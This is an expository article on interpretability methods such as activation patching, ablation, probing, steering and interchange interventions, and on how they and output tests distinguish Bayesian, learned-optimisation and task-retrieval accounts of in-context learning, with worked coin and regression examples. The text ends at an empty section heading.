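# Testing Bayesian, learned-optimisation and task-retrieval accounts of in-context learning with causal interventions

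## What is in-context learning, and how can one intervene on it?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task specified by examples in its prompt, even if nobody has named the task, while its weights stay unchanged. A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers that determine how it does so. Developers set them in pretraining, adjusting them until the network predicts a very large body of text well, and the weights normally stay fixed afterwards. Researchers have offered three accounts of how in-context learning works: the model infers a hidden task by Bayes' rule, runs a learning algorithm inside its own computation, or retrieves a task that pretraining stored in the weights. All three concern what happens inside the model, so researchers have begun to test them by changing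 its internal states and observing the output.

In a simple example of in-context learning, a competent model continues the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, wet →" with "dry". The two inputs with answers are called demonstrations, and the last input is the query. The prompt contains no instruction to give opposites, so the demonstrations are the only evidence of the task. If they were changed to "hot → hot, tall → tall", the model should continue with "wet".

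In-context learning can be studied more cleanly in small networks trained on numbers. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, and a hidden rule doubles the first and subtracts the second. The prompt shows (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1, and the query is (3, 1), so the right answer is 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the general recipe: draw a vector *w* at random, draw inputs *x*, and let each answer be the inner product of *x* and *w* plus some noise. The vector *w* is the task, which in the example is (2, −1). Word meanings play no role in this setting, and researchers can compare the network's answer with that of a textbook procedure such as least squares.

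Zhao writes the definition as $\hat{y}_\star = T_\theta(C_n, x_\star)$, where $C_n$ is the context of *n* demonstrations, $x_\star$ is the query, and $\theta$ is the weights, which are the same for every prompt. Any information the model takes from the demonstrations must therefore be in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. An experimenter can read and overwrite these numbers.

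### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, adds information about the token's position, and passes the result through a stack of layers. At each position there is one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write one layer as

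$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Unrolled over all layers, it says that the stream is the original token vector plus everything that the components have added so far. Because the contributions add up, an experimenter can delete or swap one of them and let the rest of the computation run on.

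Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three vectors from the stream: a query (unrelated to the query at the end of a prompt), a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately, and Barez and colleagues note that MLPs often recall facts. After the last layer, the model uses the stream at the final position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities.

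Components in different layers can work together. For example, the natural continuation of the sequence A B C A B is C, and Barez and colleagues describe a pair of attention heads, first found in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, that produces it. The head in the earlier layer copies each token's identity into the next position, so the position of C also carries information about the first B. The head in the later layer, called an induction head, matches the second B to that information, finds C and copies it into the prediction. This mechanism doesn't require a representation of the task, so it remains a rival explanation for success on patterned prompts.

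### Reading a state and changing it

A probe is a simple predictor trained to read some quantity from a model's activations. To test whether the residual stream at the final arrow of the word prompts carries the task, one could record that vector for a few thousand prompts, half about opposites and half about copying, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether any later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

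The probe may also compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. In the numerical setting, the demonstrations determine *w* almost completely, so a flexible enough probe could calculate *w* from a residual stream that holds only the raw pairs. One safeguard is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the quantity is absent, because it may be there in a form that a simple probe misses.

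An intervention changes a model's internal state to test how the output responds. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) contrast this with decoding, using the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supports. They attribute this more to the young field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

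### Ablation

Ablating a component means removing or neutralising it and measuring what the model can no longer do. The usual methods replace the component's output with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (*How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024) consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

Barez and colleagues express the result as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it. If a model answers 90% of the opposites prompts correctly, and 36% after a few heads are ablated, the score is 1 − 0.36/0.90 = 0.6. They recommend comparing this score with the one from ablating the same number of randomly chosen components, and checking how the ablation affects unrelated behaviour.

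A large loss justifies the claim that the model needed the component for this behaviour, on these prompts and with this replacement value, but it doesn't show what the component contributed. To answer "dry", a model must infer from the demonstrations that it should give opposites, and it must know the opposite of "wet". Damage to either ability produces the same wrong answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, that in-context learning is hard to separate from task-specific behaviour, and that many studies of mechanisms therefore use prompts without demonstrations. Studies of in-context learning itself can also run the same ablation on "The opposite of wet is", which has no demonstrations. If the model still answers "dry", the lost ability probably involves the demonstrations.

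### Activation patching and the patch score

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run. It is more selective than ablation because the experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, which controls for everything they share. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are in English and are completed with a landmark's location, so a patch between them traces only the parts of the model that handle which landmark it is. For in-context learning, the two prompts can share a query and differ in their demonstrations.

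*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides activation patching into three runs. In the clean run, the model processes "hot → cold, tall → short, wet →", and the experimenter saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it processes "hot → hot, tall → tall, wet →", and the experimenter records the output. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one chosen activation with its saved value from the clean run. The model then computes everything downstream of that activation as usual.

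To measure the effect, Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, here the logit of "dry" minus the logit of "wet", on a scale fixed by the two unpatched runs:

$$\text{patch score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and +2.5 in the patched run. The score is (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch recovers three quarters of the gap. A score of 1 means full restoration and 0 means no effect. The score can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots the clean value, or fall below 0 if it moves the logit difference further from the clean value. The score becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs have nearly equal logit differences.

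The score depends on whether it is calculated from logits or probabilities. Counting only these two words, the probability of "dry" is 0.98 in the clean run, 0.12 in the corrupted run and 0.92 in the patched run, so the same formula gives 0.93. The same change in a logit changes a probability less when the probability is near 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that only removed the model's preference, leaving both words with equal logits, would score (0 + 2)/6 = 0.33 without restoring anything. It therefore helps to check the two logits separately as well.

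The method of corrupting the prompt also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and corrupted prompts either by replacing a word with a similar one or by adding random noise to the token vectors. Peak effects were two to five times as high with noise. They suspect this is partly because noise puts the network into states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend replacing words instead.

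Patching can run in either direction. Moving clean activations into the corrupted run shows which of them are sufficient to restore the answer, while moving corrupted activations into the clean run shows which are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two imaginary components, A and B. If the answer depends on both, restoring A alone does not bring it back, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either is enough, restoring A alone brings the answer back, and corrupting A alone does no harm because B is still intact. A restored answer therefore does not show that the patched site is the only one that can produce it.

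The meaning of a patching score also depends on where the patch is made. The model computes its output from the final position's residual stream after the last layer, so patching that whole vector gives a score of 1 whatever the mechanism. A high score is more informative when the patch is made at an early layer or on a single head. Even then, a patch that turns "wet" into "dry" might have transferred the task or only the finished answer.

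### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream instead of replacing what is there. The vector is often the difference between two averages. For the word prompts, an experimenter could average the state at the final arrow over many opposites prompts and subtract the average over many copying prompts to get *v*. The experimenter then gives the model "wet →" with no demonstrations, adds α*v* at the same layer, and records how the logit of "dry" changes as the strength α increases. Barez and colleagues describe the same construction for refusal, where adding or removing one direction strongly changes how often a model declines a request.

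If the output varies with α, the direction gives control over the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues call this a "control handle" and distinguish it from the stronger claim that the model computes with a variable lying along that direction. The vector may mix several concepts, and other vectors may work as well. Evidence that the vector works across different kinds of prompt and leaves other behaviour unchanged makes the stronger claim more plausible.

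### Interchange intervention

An interchange intervention is a patch whose effect the experimenter predicts in advance. To make the prediction, the experimenter writes down an algorithm that the network might be following and specifies which activation is supposed to hold which of its variables. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) defines the operation for both the algorithm and the network. The experimenter computes the output for a base input, but gives the chosen variables the values they would have for a different input, the source.

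Suppose the algorithm first works out the task from the demonstrations and then applies it to the query. Let the base prompt be "hot → hot, tall → tall, wet →" and the source prompt be "big → small, old → young, fast →". Unpatched, the model outputs "wet" for the base and "slow" for the source. Replacing the base's task variable with the source's makes the algorithm output "dry". The experimenter then copies activations from the source run into the base run at the place where the task is thought to be represented. If the model outputs "dry", it matches the algorithm's prediction. If it outputs "slow", the patch transferred the source's answer instead of the task, and if it still outputs "wet", the patch transferred nothing that the model used. The prompts need different queries because, if both queries were "wet", transferring the task and transferring the answer would both produce "dry".

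A single pair of inputs is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps on which the algorithm and the network give the same output. The method can look for the variable in a set of directions within the activation vector, so the variable need not correspond to a single neuron. Geiger, Lu and colleagues described an early application in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), where they tested networks that judge the logical relation between two sentences. They swapped the states thought to encode the relation between two matching phrases, and counted a pair of examples as successful when the network and the algorithm gave the same output.

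High accuracy justifies claiming that the algorithm describes the network, but only for the chosen matching of variables to activations and for inputs like those tested. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) counts an algorithm as a full abstraction of the network only if the two agree for every input and every intervention, which no finite experiment can check. A different algorithm that predicts the same outputs under the same swaps would be equally accurate.

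Researchers use these terms loosely. Heimersheim and Nanda list "interchange intervention" as another name for activation patching. Mueller and colleagues use "patching" for the whole family of interventions, including replacing activations with zeros or noise, and reserve "interchange intervention" for replacing them with activations from a real alternative input. The stricter sense, with an explicit algorithm to compare against, is the one that helps in choosing between accounts of in-context learning.

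### Changing the prompt or the training

All four methods act on activations, but researchers can also intervene on the prompt. For example, they can keep the film reviews in a set of demonstrations but randomly label each one "positive" or "negative", then compare accuracy on the query with accuracy under correct labels. If accuracy hardly drops, the pairing of reviews with labels contributed little, and the model got the task from something else in the prompt, such as the subject matter or the two label words. This test shows what the output depends on, but it doesn't locate the part of the network responsible, because changing the text alters activations everywhere.

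One can also intervene on training. For example, one could train one small transformer on linear rules drawn from a fixed list of 16 vectors *w*, train another on a list of 10,000, and then test both on a rule whose vector is in neither list. The difference in their errors shows how the number of training tasks affects what a network learns to do. The training distribution can also have subtler effects. Zhao notes that a network may learn to rescale its inputs in a way that suits the typical training prompt but can hurt performance on prompts with a different spread of inputs. These experiments compare separate networks, whose internal workings may have little in common, and they need a new training run for every condition, which is one reason to use small models.

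These kinds of intervention can also be combined. Patching between two prompts already requires changing the prompt for the corrupted run. A researcher can also train one network on few tasks and another on many, run the same patch in both, and compare the scores.

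## What do the three accounts claim, and why do outputs seldom separate them?

To predict what an intervention should do, an experimenter needs an exact statement of what the network computes. Each of the three accounts can be written as a formula that turns the demonstrations and the query into a prediction. However, two of these formulas can give the same prediction for one prompt, and in some cases for every prompt.

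### Bayesian inference over tasks

The Bayesian account treats the prompt as evidence about which of many possible sources produced it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from pretraining documents. They suppose that a hidden "concept" sets the statistics of each document: a short biography, for example, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. Predicting the next word well requires working out the concept, and a model that can do this for a document can also do it for a prompt. Its prediction is

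$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{c} p(\text{output} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})$$

where *c* runs over the concepts. (Xie and colleagues write an integral, which allows for a continuous range of concepts.) The last factor is the posterior. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to the prior, which is the probability of the concept before any evidence, times the probability that the concept would produce this prompt. The whole sum is model averaging, with concepts in the role of tasks.

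A prompt differs from ordinary text because it joins unrelated examples, whereas a real biography seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the posterior still converges on the right concept as examples accumulate, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the unnatural joins obscure. Some of that information comes from the inputs themselves, as well as from their pairing with answers.

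"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tested the Bayesian account on GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens. Five concepts generated the dataset, each a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unobserved states and emits tokens as it goes. On the Bayesian account, accuracy should rise with the number and length of the examples, and the model should fail on prompts from a concept outside the training set. The task-retrieval account predicts the same, while a general learning algorithm should handle a new concept. Accuracy did rise, and a four-layer transformer failed on five new concepts. It also failed to learn in context when its training data had only one concept, but all three accounts expect that, because training on such data never rewards using the examples.

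In-context learning did not depend on attention. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and a vocabulary of 50, the four-layer transformer reached 60% accuracy, a 16-layer one 85%, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads tokens one by one, 96%. The failure on new concepts is evidence against these networks being general learners, but training on only five concepts does little to encourage general learning. The results do not distinguish Bayesian inference from retrieval.

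### Learned optimisation

According to this account, the forward pass fits a temporary set of parameters to the demonstrations. In the simplest version, the network holds an estimate *w* of the task in its activations and improves it by a step of gradient descent:

$$w' = w - \eta \nabla L(w), \qquad L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *L* is the squared error on the demonstrations, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size.

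An attention layer can carry out this step. If the estimate starts at zero, one step gives $w' = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, and the prediction for the query is

$$w' \cdot x_\star = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_\star)$$

An attention head can do this, with the inputs as keys and the answers as values, if it skips the usual step that makes its weights sum to one. For the earlier prompt, (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1 with the query (3, 1), a step of size 1 gives 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5, which is correct. One step is enough because the two inputs have length one and are at right angles. In general, the network needs more layers, each of which subtracts the current prediction from the stored answers and fits what remains.

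According to *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2024), Akyürek et al. (2022) and von Oswald et al. (2022) found that a single-attention-layer transformer, when trained on linear regression, comes to carry out a single gradient step. Larger trained networks may not do the same, since a construction shows only that suitable weights exist. The learned-optimisation account also covers other optimisers, some of which need far fewer steps than gradient descent.

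### Task retrieval

The retrieval account says that pretraining has already stored the tasks, and that the demonstrations only select among them. If the stored tasks are functions $f_1, \ldots, f_M$, and $s_i$ scores how well task *i* matches the context, hard retrieval predicts

$$\hat{y}_\star = f_{i^*}(x_\star), \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i s_i$$

Soft retrieval predicts $\sum_i a_i f_i(x_\star)$ instead, with weights $a_i$ that depend on the context and sum to one. In both versions, the demonstrations affect the choice of task but do not change the functions.

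Much of the early evidence for retrieval in large language models came from the random-label test described earlier. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran it with 16 demonstrations per prompt on tasks such as judging sentiment. They tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, using two ways of scoring answers and up to 26 datasets. If demonstrations only help a model find a stored task, random labels should do little harm, because the prompt's other clues remain. A learner with no prior knowledge should fall to chance, because random pairs contain no rule to fit. The Bayesian prediction depends on the prior. If pretraining made "label by sentiment" a likely task and "label at random" very unlikely, the posterior still favours labelling by sentiment.

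Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Other changes often lowered performance more. Replacing the input texts with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues infer that the models had learned the link between inputs and labels during pretraining, and that the demonstrations are used for "task location", a phrase from Reynolds and McDonell (2021).

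The result rules out a learner that starts with no prior estimate, but it is consistent with one that starts from a good estimate. If pretraining sets the initial *w* close to the sentiment rule and $\eta$ is small, a few random labels will barely change it. The labels still had some effect. In the worst case, a dataset of financial phrases, random labels lowered one model's performance by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also cite later work by Kim and colleagues (2022), in which reversing the labels substantially lowered classification performance.

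Pan and colleagues (2023) distinguished recognising a task, which means identifying from the demonstrations something the model can already do, from learning a task, which means picking up a new mapping from inputs to answers. The two are hard to tell apart when the task is familiar. Random labels remove the mapping but leave the clues needed for recognition. Experimenters can do the reverse by keeping the correct pairing but using arbitrary symbols as labels, such as "@" for good reviews and "#" for bad ones. Pretraining cannot have stored which symbol goes with which kind of review, so the model must get that pairing from the prompt, though it may still retrieve the idea of sentiment from its weights.

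### Two coins and one short context

A small example shows how closely the formulas agree. Suppose a network has trained on sequences of flips from two equally common coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. The context is heads, heads, tails (HHT). Coin A produces it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and coin B with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The posterior is therefore 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and model averaging predicts heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Hard retrieval picks coin A and predicts heads with probability 0.80.

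A learner that allows any bias reaches a different answer. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which is 3/5 = 0.60. Gradient descent can give exactly the same answer. Let *p* be the estimated probability of heads, starting at 1/2, and let *y* be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A gradient step on the squared error ½(*p* − *y*)² after each flip is

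$$p' = p - \eta\,(p - y)$$

With step sizes 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the estimate goes from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4, then down to 3/5. A step size of 1/(*n* + 2) at the *n*th flip gives the Bayesian answer for every sequence, not just this one, so no output can distinguish the two methods.

The other predictions differ for HHT, but not for every context:

| Context | Model averaging over A and B | Hard retrieval | Any bias allowed (uniform prior, or gradient steps) |
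|---|---|---|---|
| HHT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| HHHT | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| HHHHT | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 80 heads, 20 tails | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 60 heads, 40 tails | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Model averaging and hard retrieval soon agree, because a few more heads leave almost no doubt that the coin is A. After a long context from coin A, all three columns agree. The last row probably comes from a coin that was not in the training data. Only the learner in the last column comes close to that coin's true bias. The other two stay at 0.80, because no coin in the training data fits better.

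Feder and Urbanke (2026) ran almost this experiment in *Learning Source Structure*. They trained one two-layer transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The Bayesian account predicts that each network will match model averaging under its own training prior. Hard retrieval predicts overconfidence early in a sequence. If the networks ignored their training priors, they would behave alike. Each network followed its own Bayesian predictor at every bias and context length tested. On sequences from the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the two-coin network's loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the other network's, close to the 2.290 bits given by the exact Bayesian calculation.

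That excludes hard retrieval for the two-coin network, but it doesn't show how the network computes its predictions. The posterior for coin A depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, and the averaged prediction is 0.2 plus 0.6 times that posterior. A network could therefore produce the same prediction by passing this difference through an S-shaped curve, without working out what each coin predicts. Feder and Urbanke warn that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation".

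### Two general overlaps

The coin example has a counterpart in linear regression. Ridge regression is a standard method that picks the *w* with the smallest squared error plus a penalty on large values:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2 = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

The rows of *X* are the inputs and *y* lists the answers. If the true *w* comes from a standard normal distribution and the noise in the answers has variance $\sigma^2$, this estimate is exactly the Bayesian posterior mean. Gradient descent on the penalised error also converges to it. A network whose answers match ridge regression might therefore be running gradient descent, solving the equations directly or computing a posterior over *w*.

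The overlap remains when the data contain no noise. With fewer demonstrations than dimensions, many vectors fit the data perfectly. Panwar and colleagues report that the transformers Akyürek and colleagues studied made the same predictions as the shortest of these vectors, which is the Bayes-optimal choice. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same vector.

The other overlap is between retrieval and Bayes. Suppose the training tasks are a finite list of vectors $w^{(1)}, \ldots, w^{(M)}$, all equally common. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, write the Bayesian estimate as

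$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad a_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Each stored vector has a weight that decreases exponentially with its squared error on the demonstrations. This weighting is both model averaging over *M* tasks and soft retrieval from a store of *M* tasks. Soft retrieval is a different hypothesis only if its weights differ from the posterior, for example by favouring tasks that were easy to store.

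### Which accounts are rivals?

The accounts overlap because they answer different questions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier work by whether it studies what strategy a model follows, when in training the model follows it, or how the network implements it. A network computes a function, which is the output it gives for every possible prompt. It does so with an algorithm, which is the steps and intermediate quantities that lead to the output. Many algorithms can compute the same function, as the two routes to 0.60 show.

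Xie and colleagues make a claim about the function the network computes, describing in-context learning as a natural result of Bayesian inference "without an explicit inference algorithm". Learned optimisation is a claim about the algorithm, and it implies a definite function only once the starting point, step sizes and number of steps are specified. Retrieval is the claim that the network stores whole tasks and must draw its answers from them, which concerns both the algorithm and the function.

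The Bayesian and learned-optimisation accounts can both be true of one network. They conflict when the Bayesian account makes the stronger claim that some internal state holds the posterior and that later layers use it. Model averaging and soft retrieval are the same account if they use the same list of tasks and give each task the same weight. Hard retrieval computes a different function from model averaging, but the difference is large only while the context leaves real doubt about the task. The retrieval and learned-optimisation accounts disagree about both what function the network computes and how it computes it. Given many demonstrations of an unseen task, a network using retrieval ends up applying the closest stored task, while one using learned optimisation gets closer to the correct task.

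Panwar and colleagues' experiment on mixed tasks shows how easily people can turn a result about the function into a claim about the algorithm. They trained a 12-layer transformer on ten-dimensional linear rules from two families. The first component of *w* was 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine were random. If a network identifies the family and then solves the regression within it, its answers should match one family's solution. The Bayesian prediction weights the two solutions by the probability of each family. To infer the transformer's *w*, Panwar and colleagues recorded its answers to 20 test inputs and solved for the vector that would produce them. This vector almost exactly matched the Bayesian mixture at every context length.

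They conclude that transformers do not need to recognise the task separately, because recognition and solution are "intertwined". The data rule out an early commitment to one family, but a network could still compute the two family probabilities in one layer and the two regressions in others, then combine them to produce identical outputs. Finding out whether recognition has its own place in the network therefore requires examining internal states.

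### Tests on unseen tasks

Output tests are most informative when the accounts predict different functions, so many researchers test networks on unseen tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on lists of eight-dimensional linear rules, with up to 16 noisy demonstrations per prompt, and varied the length of the list. They tested each network on new rules drawn from the same normal distribution as the list. A network that performs Bayesian inference with the training list as its prior, which is the same as soft retrieval, should do near-perfectly on listed rules and poorly on new ones. A general learner should match ridge regression on both. At every list length, no predictor achieves a lower loss on the training tasks than the list-based one.

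With up to about 64 rules, the transformers behaved like the list-based predictor and did badly on new rules. As the list grew, they moved towards ridge regression far faster than the list-based predictor did. Raventós and colleagues also trained the networks on more examples of the same rules. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ rules (16,384 and 32,768), this made the networks more like the list-based predictor. Above the threshold, it made them more like ridge regression, even though this meant a higher loss on the training tasks than the list-based predictor would have had.

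Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network might still be retrieving rules from its list but remembering them imprecisely. They blurred each rule in the list-based predictor into a small cloud, with the width that worked best on new rules, and the transformer still did better. The threshold also rose only from about 2¹⁴ rules in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ in 32, although the number of rules needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension.

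The paper's title calls this behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the optimal predictor for the training list. Ridge regression is itself the Bayesian predictor under a normal prior, so the experiment shows which prior fits the outputs but not which algorithm produces them. It also cannot show whether a network near the threshold contains one mechanism or two.

The new rules in that experiment came from the same distribution as the training list. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left a whole region of rules out of training. Their rules were ten-dimensional vectors of length one, which form the surface of a sphere. They trained each network only on rules from a cap around one pole, with a half-angle between 15° and 180°, and tested it on rules from all over the sphere with contexts of 50 examples. A Bayesian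 predictor whose prior covers only the cap gives every rule outside the cap zero probability, however much evidence arrives, so it should fail there. Retrieval of training tasks should fail there too. Least squares, a general learner with no preference for any direction, should do equally well everywhere.

Neither prediction held for all caps. Networks trained on caps with a half-angle below about 120° did well on rules inside the cap and worse on rules outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well on all rules, including those nearly opposite the centre of the cap. Noise in the answers moved the transition to about 135°. Networks trained on small caps beat least squares when the context was short and the rule came from their own cap, as a predictor with a strong and correct prior should.

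This is good evidence against retrieval from the training tasks in the networks with wide caps. It is weaker evidence against Bayesian inference in general, because a prior that covers the whole sphere would reconcile that account with the results. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would produce the errors they measured. If the prior can be chosen after the results are known, calling a network Bayesian predicts little about its outputs.

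### When do networks memorise?

Wurgaft and colleagues try to predict the prior instead of choosing it afterwards. They compare a "memorising" predictor, which applies Bayesian inference over the training list, with a "generalising" one, which applies it over the distribution that supplied the list. They used three kinds of task: linear regression, classification, and urns of coloured balls, where the model must predict the next draw. The urn task extends the coin example above to more than two outcomes, and the two predictors correspond to the 0.68 and 0.60 answers.

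If networks always performed inference over their training tasks, they should match the memorising predictor throughout. If they always ran a general learner, they should match the generalising one. Wurgaft and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two, in which the log-odds of memorising are

$$\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta C$$

Here *N* is the amount of training, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, and $\Delta C$ is the penalty for its greater complexity. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A long list of tasks compresses poorly, so the penalty grows with task diversity. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the advantage in loss, and the network should generalise. The advantage accumulates as training continues, and the network should begin to memorise. This change should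 happen later when the list of tasks is longer.

The networks behaved this way in all three settings. The formula used the same three fitted numbers ($\alpha$, $\gamma$ and an exponent inside the complexity penalty) for checkpoints from 11 training runs. Over 72 combinations of network width, context length and task dimension, its predictions explained on average 97% of the variance in the regression outputs and agreed with 92% of the classification outputs. The time at which networks switched to memorising grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as the formula implies.

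Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks with high task diversity drift slowly towards memorising. This partly conflicts with Raventós and colleagues, who saw networks above the threshold move only towards ridge regression. Networks above the threshold may therefore switch to memorising very slowly rather than never. The formula allows for both possibilities, since the switching time can approach infinity when the two predictors give nearly the same outputs.

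Wurgaft and colleagues made these predictions without looking at the networks' weights. This makes the fit more impressive, but the fit can't show how the networks compute their outputs. An output halfway between the two predictors could come from two circuits whose results the network adds, or from one circuit that computes something in between. Their analysis also covers only sequences from the training tasks.

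### A consistency test for large language models

Nobody knows the list of tasks in a large language model's training data, so nobody can calculate its ideal predictor. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that Bayesian predictors must have whatever their prior, as long as the order of the data carries no information. It is called the martingale property:

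$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n})$$

Given the same data, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one. In the two-coin example, model averaging gives heads a probability of 0.68 after HHT. If the next flip is heads, the forecast rises to 0.765, and if it is tails, it falls to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, so the forecast for the flip after next is the same. If a model fails this test, its forecasts shift on average when its own sampled outputs are added to the context.

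Bayesian inference should pass this test, and so should the gradient learner $p' = p - \eta(p - y)$. For any step size, the average value of *y* under the learner's own forecast is *p*, so the average change is zero. Hard retrieval should fail. After HHT it forecasts 0.80, but a further tails would tie the two coins and move the forecast to 0.5, so its average forecast for the following flip is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 rather than 0.80.

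Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In the coin test, they showed each model 50 flips and had it generate more. When the models generated 25 flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated, and in a test with symptoms and diseases written as text, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated. A Bayesian predictor should also become more certain at a known rate as data accumulate, but Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did so too slowly. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

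That conclusion is sound for exact Bayesian inference over sources whose draws are independent. It is less clear for approximate inference, because small errors add up. Falck and colleagues point out that a model with probability *p* of making an error at each step will make at least one error in *m* steps with probability $1 - (1-p)^m$. If *p* is 1%, this probability is 22% over 25 flips and 63% over 100. They therefore kept most of their tests short, and the failures with normally distributed numbers occurred within 50 steps.

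The assumption that order carries no information matters more. Order does carry information in ordinary text, and a Bayesian predictor trained on text could reasonably expect the same of a list of flips. Xie and colleagues' concepts also generate sequences in which order matters, and reordering the same four examples changed their small transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Passing the test would have been weak evidence of Bayesian inference either way, because a gradient learner with a constant step size of 1/3 also satisfies the martingale property. That learner predicts heads with probability 0.52 after HHT and 0.70 after THH, whereas a Bayesian predictor that treats flips as independent would give the same probability after both.

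### Different beliefs behind the same prediction

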